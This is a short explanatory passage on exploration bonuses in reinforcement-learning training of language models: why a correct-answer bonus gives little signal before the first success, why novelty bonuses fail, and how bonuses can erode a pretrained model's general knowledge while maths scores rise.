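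A bonus for correct answers, unlike a count bonus in a maze, gives no reward before the first success. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts and writes answers in groups of 16, about 85 per cent of the groups contain no correct answer and so receive no bonus. The bonus mainly encourages the model to find more ways of solving problems it can already solve.

Rewarding novelty in wrong answers would restore the incentive to explore before the first success, but wrong answers can be novel in far too many ways. A 50-by-50 grid has 2,500 squares, so an agent can visit them all. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write 2.5 billion sequences of just two tokens, and most of them are meaningless. The model could produce endless novelty through its own actions, like the maze agent with the television.

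The comparison also fails because a pretrained language model starts with knowledge and skills that a bonus can damage. A new Atari agent acts at random, so a bad bonus mostly wastes its training time. The self-certainty bonus damaged what the robot's policy had learned from demonstrations. Poor value estimates can cause similar damage. When Wang and colleagues updated their web agent using only one-step value estimates, its success rate fell from about 31 to 25 per cent early in training, then recovered after the estimates improved.

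The web agent could recover because its task reward measured the ability it had lost. A maths reward can't restore lost general knowledge. Punjwani and Goldblum point out that a model could forget most of Wikipedia and still earn a high maths reward. In their experiment, the models trained with the direct bonus improved at maths but got worse on the general tests, so the maths results alone would have shown only an improvement.
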